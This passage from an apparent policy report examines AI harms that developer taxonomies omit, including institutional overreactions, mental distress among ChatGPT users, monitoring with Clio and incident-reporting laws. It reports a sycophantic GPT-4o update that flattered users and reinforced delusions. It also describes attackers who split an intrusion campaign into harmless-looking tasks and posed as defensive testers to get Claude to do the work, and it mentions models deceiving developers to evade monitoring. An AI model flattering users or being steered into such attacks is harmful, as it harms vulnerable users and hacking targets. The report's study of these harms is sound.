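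*Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that operators took hundreds of sites offline, and that several governments took down some of their own before the fixes came out. The Dutch government suspended DigiD, which people use to log in to public services. Japanese banks and airlines also took services offline.

Beliefs about AI made the danger seem more urgent. Greig wrote that most attackers with AI could produce a working exploit in under an hour. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said officials had expected attackers to move much faster than they did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed.

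The fear had some basis, though. Corvin (2026) reported on 28 October, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. The Hacker News (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* that attackers also reached password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) at a European government body.

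These breaches suggest that at least some of the shutdowns protected websites. The case is strongest for operators who had no fix to install, because they had few other ways to protect their sites quickly. Roughly half of all PHP websites ran versions too old to receive a fix. Operators who could have updated a site within an hour had less reason to leave it offline for a day.

Whittaker concluded that mass break-ins were largely averted, but it is hard to know how much the shutdowns contributed, because many operators also installed the fixes quickly and the flaws were difficult to exploit. Comparing countries could help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) cites a Dutch newspaper report that many countries reacted less drastically than the Netherlands. If similar countries that kept their services online suffered no more breaches,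 the Dutch response would look disproportionate in hindsight.

The harm from the outages is just as uncertain. News reports named the services that went down, but researchers would need records from those services to learn how many people missed a payment or a deadline. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

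The third case involved unreleased models. While testing them, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December 2026. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

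Officials had already begun to react. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and also saw no immediate threat. The NSA's advice looks protective, because the networks had to switch eventually and the announcement gave them a good reason to hurry.

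Investors also reacted, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply, as Bloomingbit (2026) reported in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*. People who sold at the lower price may have lost money, while those who bought from them may gain. The fall may have had other causes too. The companies did not disclose which algorithms were weak, which made an attack harder but also kept outsiders from judging whether the sellers were mistaken.

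### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people usually divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a system fails or a person abuses it. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if AI helped one country track another's nuclear forces, the second country might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even though no system had failed and nobody had misused one.

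In the school, the last step is the detector's error, but a structural analysis would start earlier, with chatbots that can write a good essay for almost nothing. Every good essay then becomes a little suspect, and the school has to show that its grades still mean something. A better detector is the obvious remedy and would flag fewer honest pupils, but teachers might then trust it more and listen less to the pupils it still gets wrong.

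Structural risk is a broad idea, so it is hard to turn into a category that different people would apply consistently. Institutional reactions are easier to record because somebody made a decision on a particular date. But recording only decisions would miss some structural harms, such as distrust that grows between teachers and pupils without any decision being made.

### Why developers leave these harms out

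Broad catalogues include some effects on society, such as lost jobs and damage to creative economies. But harm from an institution's response to language models is not among the 21 headings in DeepMind's 2021 catalogue, or on the lists of risks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta track. There are at least six possible explanations.

The June order supports the explanation that the model is the unit of analysis. Domino and Weedon point out that the discussion focused on the model's capabilities and on risk thresholds, and that Anthropic followed up with a framework for rating jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). Its first proposal rated a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can find it. None of these scores covers what happens to users if a government overestimates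 the jailbreak. The framework might still prevent such a mistake, since Anthropic wanted to give governments a shared standard for deciding when to act.

The usual risk management standards do not require such a narrow focus, so developers who leave institutions out are choosing to do so. Ziosi and colleagues include downstream uses and wider social and political factors in the context that an organisation should describe at the start.

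OpenAI's requirement that tracked risks be measurable, net new and fast only partly explains why harms that come through institutions' reactions are left out. Institutions can react very quickly. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. Some results are also easy to measure, such as the number of days a model was offline. Most reactions do fail OpenAI's criteria on other grounds, but the criteria apply only to tracked lists, so they cannot explain why a broad catalogue has no entry for wrongly accused pupils.

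Developers' risk frameworks already cover harms that other people cause. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they concentrate more on deliberate misuse than the frameworks of industries such as aviation, which mostly try to prevent unintended failures. Since developers list a harm even when it depends on a terrorist's decision, they shouldn't leave one out because a school chose the detector and the punishment.

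A developer can block a terrorist's account but has no authority over a school. It can still affect what the school does, and OpenAI itself supplied part of the pathway to harm when it released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023. In the company's tests, the tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI warned about these errors and withdrew the tool in July because of its low accuracy.

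Engineers may know little about schools, but a developer can hire or consult people who do. Such expertise probably helps, but even a well-connected company can fail to predict an institution's decision. By its own account, Anthropic had been working closely with several government departments for weeks before the government ordered restrictions on its models. The government had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic nevertheless called the order a misunderstanding. The German officials who expected faster attacks had similar trouble predicting what hackers would do.

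**Naming the risk could hurt the developer.** A pupil's lawyer might use an entry about false accusations to argue that the developer foresaw the harm. An entry about government overreaction might look like lobbying. Both worries are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that they have kept anything off a developer's list. Companies also have a reason to record the same events as risks to themselves, because a sudden ban costs them money. Under ISO 31000's broad definition of risk, the June order was a risk to Anthropic's objectives. A company could therefore plan for its own losses from a ban without ever listing the losses to its users.

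**Reactions depend on what developers say.** Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as capable of advanced cybersecurity work and safe for the public because of its safeguards. It had also said openly that people would probably find ways around those safeguards. The first report of a bypass might reasonably alarm an official who believed all of this. The government never fully explained its reasoning, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's statements caused the order.

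To include this pathway, a developer would have to list its own announcements as a risk source. That is uncomfortable, and it could be dangerous if staff concluded that they should say less about what a model can do, because governments need accurate warnings, including alarming ones. Careful wording does not always prevent a market reaction. In the cryptography statement, the companies briefed officials first and said that there was no immediate threat, but Bitcoin still fell.

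The focus on models is the best supported of these explanations, and it makes some of the others more likely. For example, a company that assesses only models has little reason to include a teacher or a former regulator on the team that writes the taxonomy.

### Who should judge a reaction

Developers could reply that governments and the organisations that use their products are better placed to judge reactions. A government may have secret intelligence about an attacker. A school knows its pupils and has to answer to their parents. A developer has a financial interest in calling every restriction on its products disproportionate. These are good reasons to let the institution decide how to react.

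They are weaker reasons to assume that the institution will decide well. Saif Khan, an adviser in the previous US administration, called the government's June actions an overreaction and said it had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS. In August the government reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

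The Atlantic Council proposed that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model and allow companies to appeal. Before issuing an emergency order, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 order, which lasted 19 days, but a written finding would have let others check whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

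A developer often has facts that an institution needs for such a judgement. Anthropic could show that weaker models matched Fable 5's results, but it did so in detail only after the order. A chatbot's developer can tell schools that its product cannot reliably recognise its own writing. Listing a possible reaction in a taxonomy gives the developer a reason to prepare this information early, though the institution still decides how to act.

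### What a usable entry would contain

An entry such as "institutions may overreact to AI" would fit almost any case and help nobody design a test. A useful one would describe a particular pathway and include a rule for deciding when a reaction counts as a harm. For schools, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A chatbot can write an essay that gets a good mark |
| Belief | Teachers think that many pupils cheat and that a detector can identify them |
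| Reaction | The school punishes pupils whose essays the detector flags |
| Who bears the cost | Honest pupils, particularly those writing in a second language |
| Who gains | Pupils who would otherwise lose out to cheats |
| When it counts as a harm | The school punishes an honest pupil, or punishes anyone without other evidence or a chance to appeal |
| State of the evidence | Good on some detectors' errors, poor on the number of pupils wrongly punished |
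| Warning sign | Many pupils win their appeals |
| What the developer can do | Train the chatbot not to judge who wrote a text, and let pupils export a record of how they used it |
| Responsibility | A named member of staff, with a date for review |

The field for who gains is meant to stop developers from treating every restriction as a harm. The evidence field lets them list a pathway before anyone has measured it well.

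For an order like the one in June, the most useful field would list the measures the developer can take. Before a launch, Anthropic could run the model's most worrying outputs through weaker models and give officials the comparison. It could also build a way to suspend one group of users without cutting off the others, and have someone ready to answer officials within the hour. These measures should never include keeping quiet about a dangerous capability, because an institution that learns of the danger late has less time to choose a proportionate response.

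## Establishing who noticed a harm first

Noticing a harm can mean predicting it, seeing an early sign, describing a case, measuring how common it is or changing a product because of it, and a different organisation may do each of these. When a harm becomes widely known, the developer may therefore say that it had been studying the problem for years while critics say that outsiders had to point it out, and both can be right.

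### Five dates for each harm

An investigator can trace how people discovered a harm by looking for five dates and naming who was behind each:

1. First prediction: someone publishes an argument that the harm could happen.
2. First private signal: someone sees evidence of it but does not publish it, such as an odd test result or a complaint.
3. First public report: someone describes an actual case in public.
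4. First measurement: someone estimates how common or severe the harm is and explains the method.
5. First change: the developer alters its model, product, rules or tests because of the harm.

These events can happen in any order. A developer may fix a problem before anybody has measured it, or measure it and fix nothing.

The investigator should define the harm and the product before starting, because the definitions can determine who counts as noticing first. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that even brief use of such a simple program could cause delusional thinking in ordinary people. If the harm is "chatbots cause delusions", he warned of it before any of today's AI developers existed, but if it is "ChatGPT reinforces a user's delusions", the first public report can't predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

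Private signals are the hardest to date. Outsiders usually learn of one only if the developer discloses it or a court makes the developer hand over documents. The developer may have received the signal before the date they find, so it can look slower to notice the harm than it was. Documents from the time are better evidence than later accounts, which are unreliable. A company may exaggerate how early it knew to look attentive, or claim it learned later than it did if it faces a lawsuit.

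### Mental distress among ChatGPT users

DeepMind's 2021 catalogue predicted emotional dependence in fairly general terms, listing overreliance on systems that seem human. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard made a more specific prediction in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin, suggesting that chatbots could generate delusions in people prone to psychosis.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) described an early private signal. During testing by red-teamers and internal users, the company had seen people use language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but promised to study how such effects might develop over longer periods. It suggested that friendship with a model could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships, and that a model's memory of past conversations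 could encourage dependence. Some news outlets then reported OpenAI's warning, for example in *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024), so their coverage followed the developer's own disclosure.

OpenAI had reasons for concern beyond its own tests, because public reports about other companies' chatbots had begun before the system card and continued after it. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

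In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published some of the early research on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used the chatbot most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although this does not show that heavy use made them lonely.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company wrote that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional overreliance.

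Reports about ChatGPT itself soon followed. In May, Rolling Stone reported accounts from people who said their relatives had developed spiritual delusions while using the chatbot, and The New York Times reported similar cases in June. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that its software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI's systems had internal warning signs about him while he was alive, but it is less clear that any person had noticed them.

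The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. These claims are allegations, but courts can make companies disclose internal documents, which could change the known date of the first private sign of a harm.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, and named long conversations as one area where it needed stronger safeguards. It also reported that GPT-5, launched earlier that month, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company was already working on better tests for distress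 when GPT-5 launched, and it updated the model again on 3 October.

For mental distress among ChatGPT users, the five dates look like this:

| Event | Date | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 2021 for emotional reliance, 2023 for delusions | DeepMind's researchers; a psychiatrist |
| First private signal | By August 2024, for emotional reliance | OpenAI and its testers |
| First public report of serious harm | May 2025, for delusions | Relatives, through a magazine |
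| First measurement | March 2025 for emotional reliance, October 2025 for signs of psychosis and suicidal intent | OpenAI and MIT; OpenAI |
| First change | April 2025 for sycophancy, August to October 2025 for responses to distress | OpenAI, after complaints about the sycophancy |

These are the earliest events in the public record, and new documents could reveal earlier ones. No single group was first in every case. OpenAI saw signs of emotional reliance and disclosed them publicly months before the reports of delusions, but outsiders were the first to predict the delusions and to describe people who had them.

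### What OpenAI's usage figures added

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. It also gave scores for how often two versions of GPT-5 responded as its guidelines required in deliberately difficult conversations:

| Area | Share of weekly users showing signs | August version of GPT-5 | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
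| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so the three numbers can't be added together.

No outsider could have produced these figures, because only OpenAI had the conversations. OpenAI explained that they are still uncertain, because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the signs it detects are rare. If 500 of every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector flagged 400 of them and wrongly flagged 300 others, the estimate would be 0.07% instead of the true 0.05%, and 43% of the flagged users would have been flagged wrongly.

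The figures also do not show how much distress ChatGPT caused. Any popular product will have some users with psychosis, and a chatbot might make their condition worse, improve it or have no effect. To find out, researchers would need to follow ChatGPT users over time and compare them with similar people who used it less or not at all.

OpenAI used the word "taxonomies" for its guides to these sensitive conversations and the responses it wants. Its guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI first mapped the possible harms and began to measure them, then asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions. In the same announcement, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. This was about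 14 months after it named emotional reliance in the system card.

### Which kind of failure was this?

As described earlier, a harm can be missed in four ways: nobody lists it, no safety framework tracks it, nobody measures it properly, or nobody acts on the measurement. Which of these applies differs for each part of this case.

OpenAI gave emotional reliance a section in the GPT-4o system card, but it was not one of the four risks that the company's framework then tracked. The card also describes work by two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, but they tested the model's autonomy and capacity for scheming rather than emotional reliance. OpenAI had described the risk publicly without setting a threshold or a deadline for dealing with it.

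OpenAI could reply that its framework was for catastrophes, and that emotional reliance develops slowly and a developer can correct it. That is a fair reason not to track emotional reliance as a catastrophic risk, but a weaker reason to have no standard test for it. The 2025 update shows that a company can add such a test without changing its framework.

The case of delusions is closer to a failure to list the harm. DeepMind's heading on overreliance was too general to lead a tester to check whether a model confirms a user's false beliefs. Østergaard's article was specific enough, but a developer would have had to find it and take it seriously.

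OpenAI's problem with suicide risk was mainly in measuring it. The company already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm when it admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. It later built a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in them.

The scores in the table fit this account. The August version of GPT-5 did best on suicide, the only one of the three areas that OpenAI had long included in its standard tests. Testing may have led to better training, but the three sets of conversations may also have differed in difficulty, so the scores are only suggestive.

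The sycophantic update came closest to a failure to act, because OpenAI released the model even though some testers had doubts. Those doubts were based on testers' impressions, and the measurements OpenAI had were favourable. A specific test for sycophancy would have made the doubts harder to dismiss.

### A spying campaign that Anthropic found

Judging developers only by a case in which outsiders saw much of the harm would be unfair, because developers also report misuse themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

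The same method gives a very different result here. DeepMind researchers had listed help with malicious code as a risk in 2021, so the prediction came from outside Anthropic. Anthropic itself noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned accounts and notified affected organisations. Its November announcement contained the first public report and the first measurement.

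Anthropic had an advantage over the targets because it could connect many requests from the same accounts. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they were doing defensive testing. A target could see an intruder on its network but probably not that an AI model was running much of the attack.

Anthropic also controlled nearly all the evidence. Some security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for anyone to check its account. OpenAI's regular reports on malicious uses it has stopped, which the Future of Life Institute counts in its favour, are similarly limited. Outsiders can count the campaigns a company announces but not those it missed or kept private, so these reports show that developers sometimes notice a harm first, but not how often.

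### What developers and outsiders publish

Two cases are too few to show which side generally does better. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a much larger scale, but they measured how detailed published evaluations were, not who first noticed a harm. They examined the reports that developers released with 186 models, including blog posts, technical papers and system cards. They also collected evaluations published after release and interviewed ten people who worked on AI models or evaluations.

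The first version of the study, from November 2025, used 183 post-release sources. Of these, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 from developers assessing their own models, and 18 from developers assessing both their own and other companies' models. A later version used 248 sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties.

The researchers took seven dimensions of social impact from earlier work by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on every dimension:

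- 0 for no evaluation
- 1 for a vague statement, such as "we check for bias"
- 2 for a concrete result without enough explanation of the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly

For environmental and financial costs, they adjusted the scale to give a developer a score of 1 for reporting facts that others could use to estimate the cost, such as the type of chip.

Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.72 in the first version and 0.77 later, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.62 and then 2.64. Developers' reports were also much less detailed on six of the seven dimensions in a statistical model that allowed for differences between companies, countries and years. That analysis provided little information about the seventh, the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, because there were no third-party evaluations to compare.

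The later version gives these figures for each dimension:

| Dimension | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
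| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

There are far more evaluations than sources because one paper can test many models.

### How silence affected the averages

The headline comparison counts missing information against developers but apparently not against third parties. If a developer released a model and wrote nothing about privacy, its report scored zero for privacy. But there was no third-party report to score when no outsider tested that model for privacy, and judging from the published counts, nothing was added to the third-party average.

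The release reports have 1,302 scores (186 reports on seven dimensions), and 873 of them are zeros for missing evaluations. The average of all 1,302 is about 0.56. This is lower than the study's figure of 0.77, apparently because that figure also includes evaluations that developers published later. Without the zeros, which the third-party average effectively excludes, the release reports average about 1.7. That is still well below the third-party average of 2.64, but the gap is roughly half the one between 0.77 and 2.64.

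The researchers' search method also favored third parties. They searched for research on these particular subjects and, apart from leaderboards, mostly accepted peer-reviewed papers. A paper about bias in language models will naturally include more detail on how bias was measured than a system card, which has to cover everything from coding to chemistry. The comparison is therefore good evidence that third-party evaluations contain more detail, but weaker evidence that third parties check every model.

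Third parties evaluate some developers' models far more often than others'. The first version found 263 third-party evaluations of sensitive content for OpenAI's models, 98 for Anthropic's and one for models from G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. But outsiders filled some gaps. xAI scored zero on all seven dimensions for its three releases, while third parties had evaluated its models for sensitive content 38 times.

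The scores seem fairly reliable. Nobody calculated agreement between coders for the first version, but for the later one Reuel and colleagues had two people score 390 items independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for release reports and 0.83 for later sources, and the coders chose the same score 85% of the time. However, a badly designed test can get a 3 if its makers describe it fully, so a high score does not mean that an evaluation was good.

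### Why developers reported less over time

Developers' reports became less detailed in several areas. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of this drop could reflect a change in which companies were releasing models, so comparisons within one company are more informative. Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 1 for Llama 4.

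The decline had exceptions. Meta still got full marks for environmental reporting on Llama 4, and average reporting on bias across all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. The third quarter included only 11 models, so a few detailed reports could have caused the rise.

Some interviewees gave reasons that had little to do with whether a company knew about a harm. One person at a for-profit company said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that companies often ran evaluations only if they would "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad.

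Others said that good tests do not exist for many social impacts and that designing them takes a lot of time. They said sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to measure and partly because companies understand how a toxic answer can damage their reputation.

Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the study does not name their employers. Their remarks help explain developers' motives but can't show how common each motive is. They also show why the lack of a published evaluation is poor evidence that a developer failed to notice a harm. The developer may have run the test and withheld the result, or published it later. For example, OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared about a year and a half after the model.

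The study also leaves out effects on society, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of power. Reuel and colleagues restricted it to properties that evaluators can often assess without knowing how people will use a model. Its seven dimensions do not include emotional reliance or a school's false accusation against an honest pupil. Outsiders may be better at noticing such harms, but Reuel and colleagues did not test this.

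### What each side can see

Developers can best see how people use their products. They can count conversations, link requests from one account and compare behaviour before and after an update. They also know what data they trained a model on, what the training cost and whom they paid to label data or moderate content. Outsiders can estimate some of this, but Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of labour conditions, which are hard to study without information from the developer.

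Even developers lack some of this information. An interviewee at a nonprofit model developer said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal a data centre's postcode. Without it, a developer can't accurately calculate the environmental impact of the electricity it uses.

Outsiders can see what happens to a user offline. OpenAI can detect a message that suggests mania, but relatives are more likely to know that the user has stopped sleeping or left a job. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could measure the bromide in his blood, but they never saw the conversation, which OpenAI could presumably have looked for.

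Outsiders also know more about the setting in which a chatbot is used. A teacher can tell whether a pupil has used one to avoid learning or to understand a difficult text, even though the two conversations might look alike to the developer. Outsiders are also freer to publish bad results, which helps explain why they contribute so much on bias, where the company has a reputation to protect.

Outsiders' evidence has its own biases. Journalists look for striking cases, lawyers present the facts that help their clients, and academics may study whichever model is easiest to use. They usually don't know how many people used the same product without being harmed. Five reports of delusions could be the first signs of a widespread problem or five rare events among hundreds of millions of users, and only the developer has the records to start telling which.

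### Military use as an emerging harm

In the *AI Safety Index*, outsiders try to judge companies on evidence from both sides. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies and organised them under 37 indicators. Seven experts graded each company in six domains, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

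The grades reflect the institute's priorities as well as the companies' conduct. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

This edition added two indicators on current harms, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on how they govern military use of their models. The reviewers described the industry's move into military work as an emerging harm. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military applications.

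Avin and colleagues saw the danger before the reviewers did, and included AI weapons in their 2018 work on global catastrophes. The companies' own bans suggest that they had also foreseen problems, but they relaxed those bans as they sought defence contracts. The reviewers added a judgement that military use had become a present harm, and an indicator for comparing companies.

Developers usually know the most about how people use their models, but military use is another exception. The institute reports that journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the system had been used, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer that can't see what a military customer does with its model may have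 to learn of a harm from journalists.

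## Collecting reports after deployment and revising the taxonomy

Journalists are only one of the channels through which a developer learns about harm after a release. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI lists automated monitoring, concerns raised by employees, feedback from users, notice from regulators or the press, and its own review of activity on and off its products. Developers can also study patterns of use, track organised attackers and read incident databases. Each channel finds some harms far more easily than others:

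| Channel | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | Known kinds of misuse, quickly and on a huge scale | Harms that nobody has built a classifier for |
| Analysis of usage patterns | Unexpected uses that many people share | Rare cases and whatever happens offline |
| Threat-intelligence work | Attackers who coordinate many accounts | Harms with no attacker |
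| User complaints | Sudden changes that annoy people | Harms that users don't recognise, and harms to non-users |
| Outside flaw reports | Weaknesses that a skilled tester can reproduce | Slow harms and problems with no obvious recipient |
| Incident databases | Patterns across several companies' products | Events that never reach the news |
| Regulators | Severe events that fit a legal definition | Almost everything else |
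| The press | Striking harms, including harms to non-users | Gradual harms, and how common any harm is |

User complaints reveal some harms better than others. ChatGPT users quickly objected to a 2025 update that made the chatbot more flattering, but someone whose chatbot agrees with their delusion is unlikely to complain.

When OpenAI learns of a possible incident, staff decide whether it qualifies as one, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Investigators look for the root cause and the extent of the damage. They then work on longer-term fixes and may write a retrospective. The published procedure doesn't include checking whether the event fits an existing risk category. OpenAI considers incidents across the industry when it reviews the framework, but it only has to do this review once a year.

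### How Clio finds patterns in conversations

Most monitoring looks for things a developer already worries about. Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to find uses that nobody had anticipated. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic or the task. Software records simpler features, such as the number of turns.
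2. Other software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges what may be thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by, for example, how often the model refused.

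Anthropic protects privacy at several points in Clio. The model leaves private details out of the descriptions and summaries, Clio drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a check of 5,000 conversations, no private data remained in the final clusters, which Tamkin and colleagues offer as evidence rather than a formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from summaries like these.

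Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford to repeat it often.

For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one run, staff found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, so Anthropic banned them.

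Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and Anthropic compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Such comparisons can show a developer where a category's definition is too broad or too narrow.

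Clio's main weakness is that it can miss rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. In a sample of a million conversations, that minimum would remove any pattern rarer than one in 20,000. Questions about replacing chloride in one's diet might well be that rare. Safety runs keep small clusters, but Tamkin and colleagues still consider Clio unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also warn that it can't prove a harm is absent.

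Clio analyses only conversations, not what people do afterwards. But conversations can still contain evidence of how institutions react. For example, pupils whose schools have wrongly accused them of cheating may ask a chatbot to help them write an appeal. A developer could notice the problem from a growing cluster of such requests, even if its own model had no part in the accusations.

### Reports from outside researchers

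People who find a problem with a model often don't know whom to tell. Shayne Longpre and other researchers argued in 2025 that channels for reporting AI flaws weren't simple to use or compatible with one another. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw needn't involve an attacker or have harmed anyone yet.

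The existing systems were mostly narrower. The forms examined from Anthropic and Google accepted only vulnerability reports, while OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Reporters wanted short forms, but developers needed details such as the model version and whether the person had used a website, an app or another company's product.

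A flaw that affects several companies' models is especially hard to report, because recipients don't normally pass reports on and the person who found it has to contact each company. Reports about child sexual abuse material carry a legal risk, since collecting or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues proposed FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting every kind of flaw and incident. It has six required fields and shows further questions based on the first answers. The reporter can send the same report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases, or download it without sending it.

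The form would help a teacher who wants to report that a chatbot falsely claimed to have written a pupil's essay. It would help less if the school's rules were at fault, because the form can route reports only to organisations that have agreed to receive them. Developers would also have to read any additional reports they received.

### Incident-reporting laws

Some reports are compulsory. By late 2026, duties to report incidents with the most capable models applied in California and the European Union, and New York's were about to start:

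| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
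| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm
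- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

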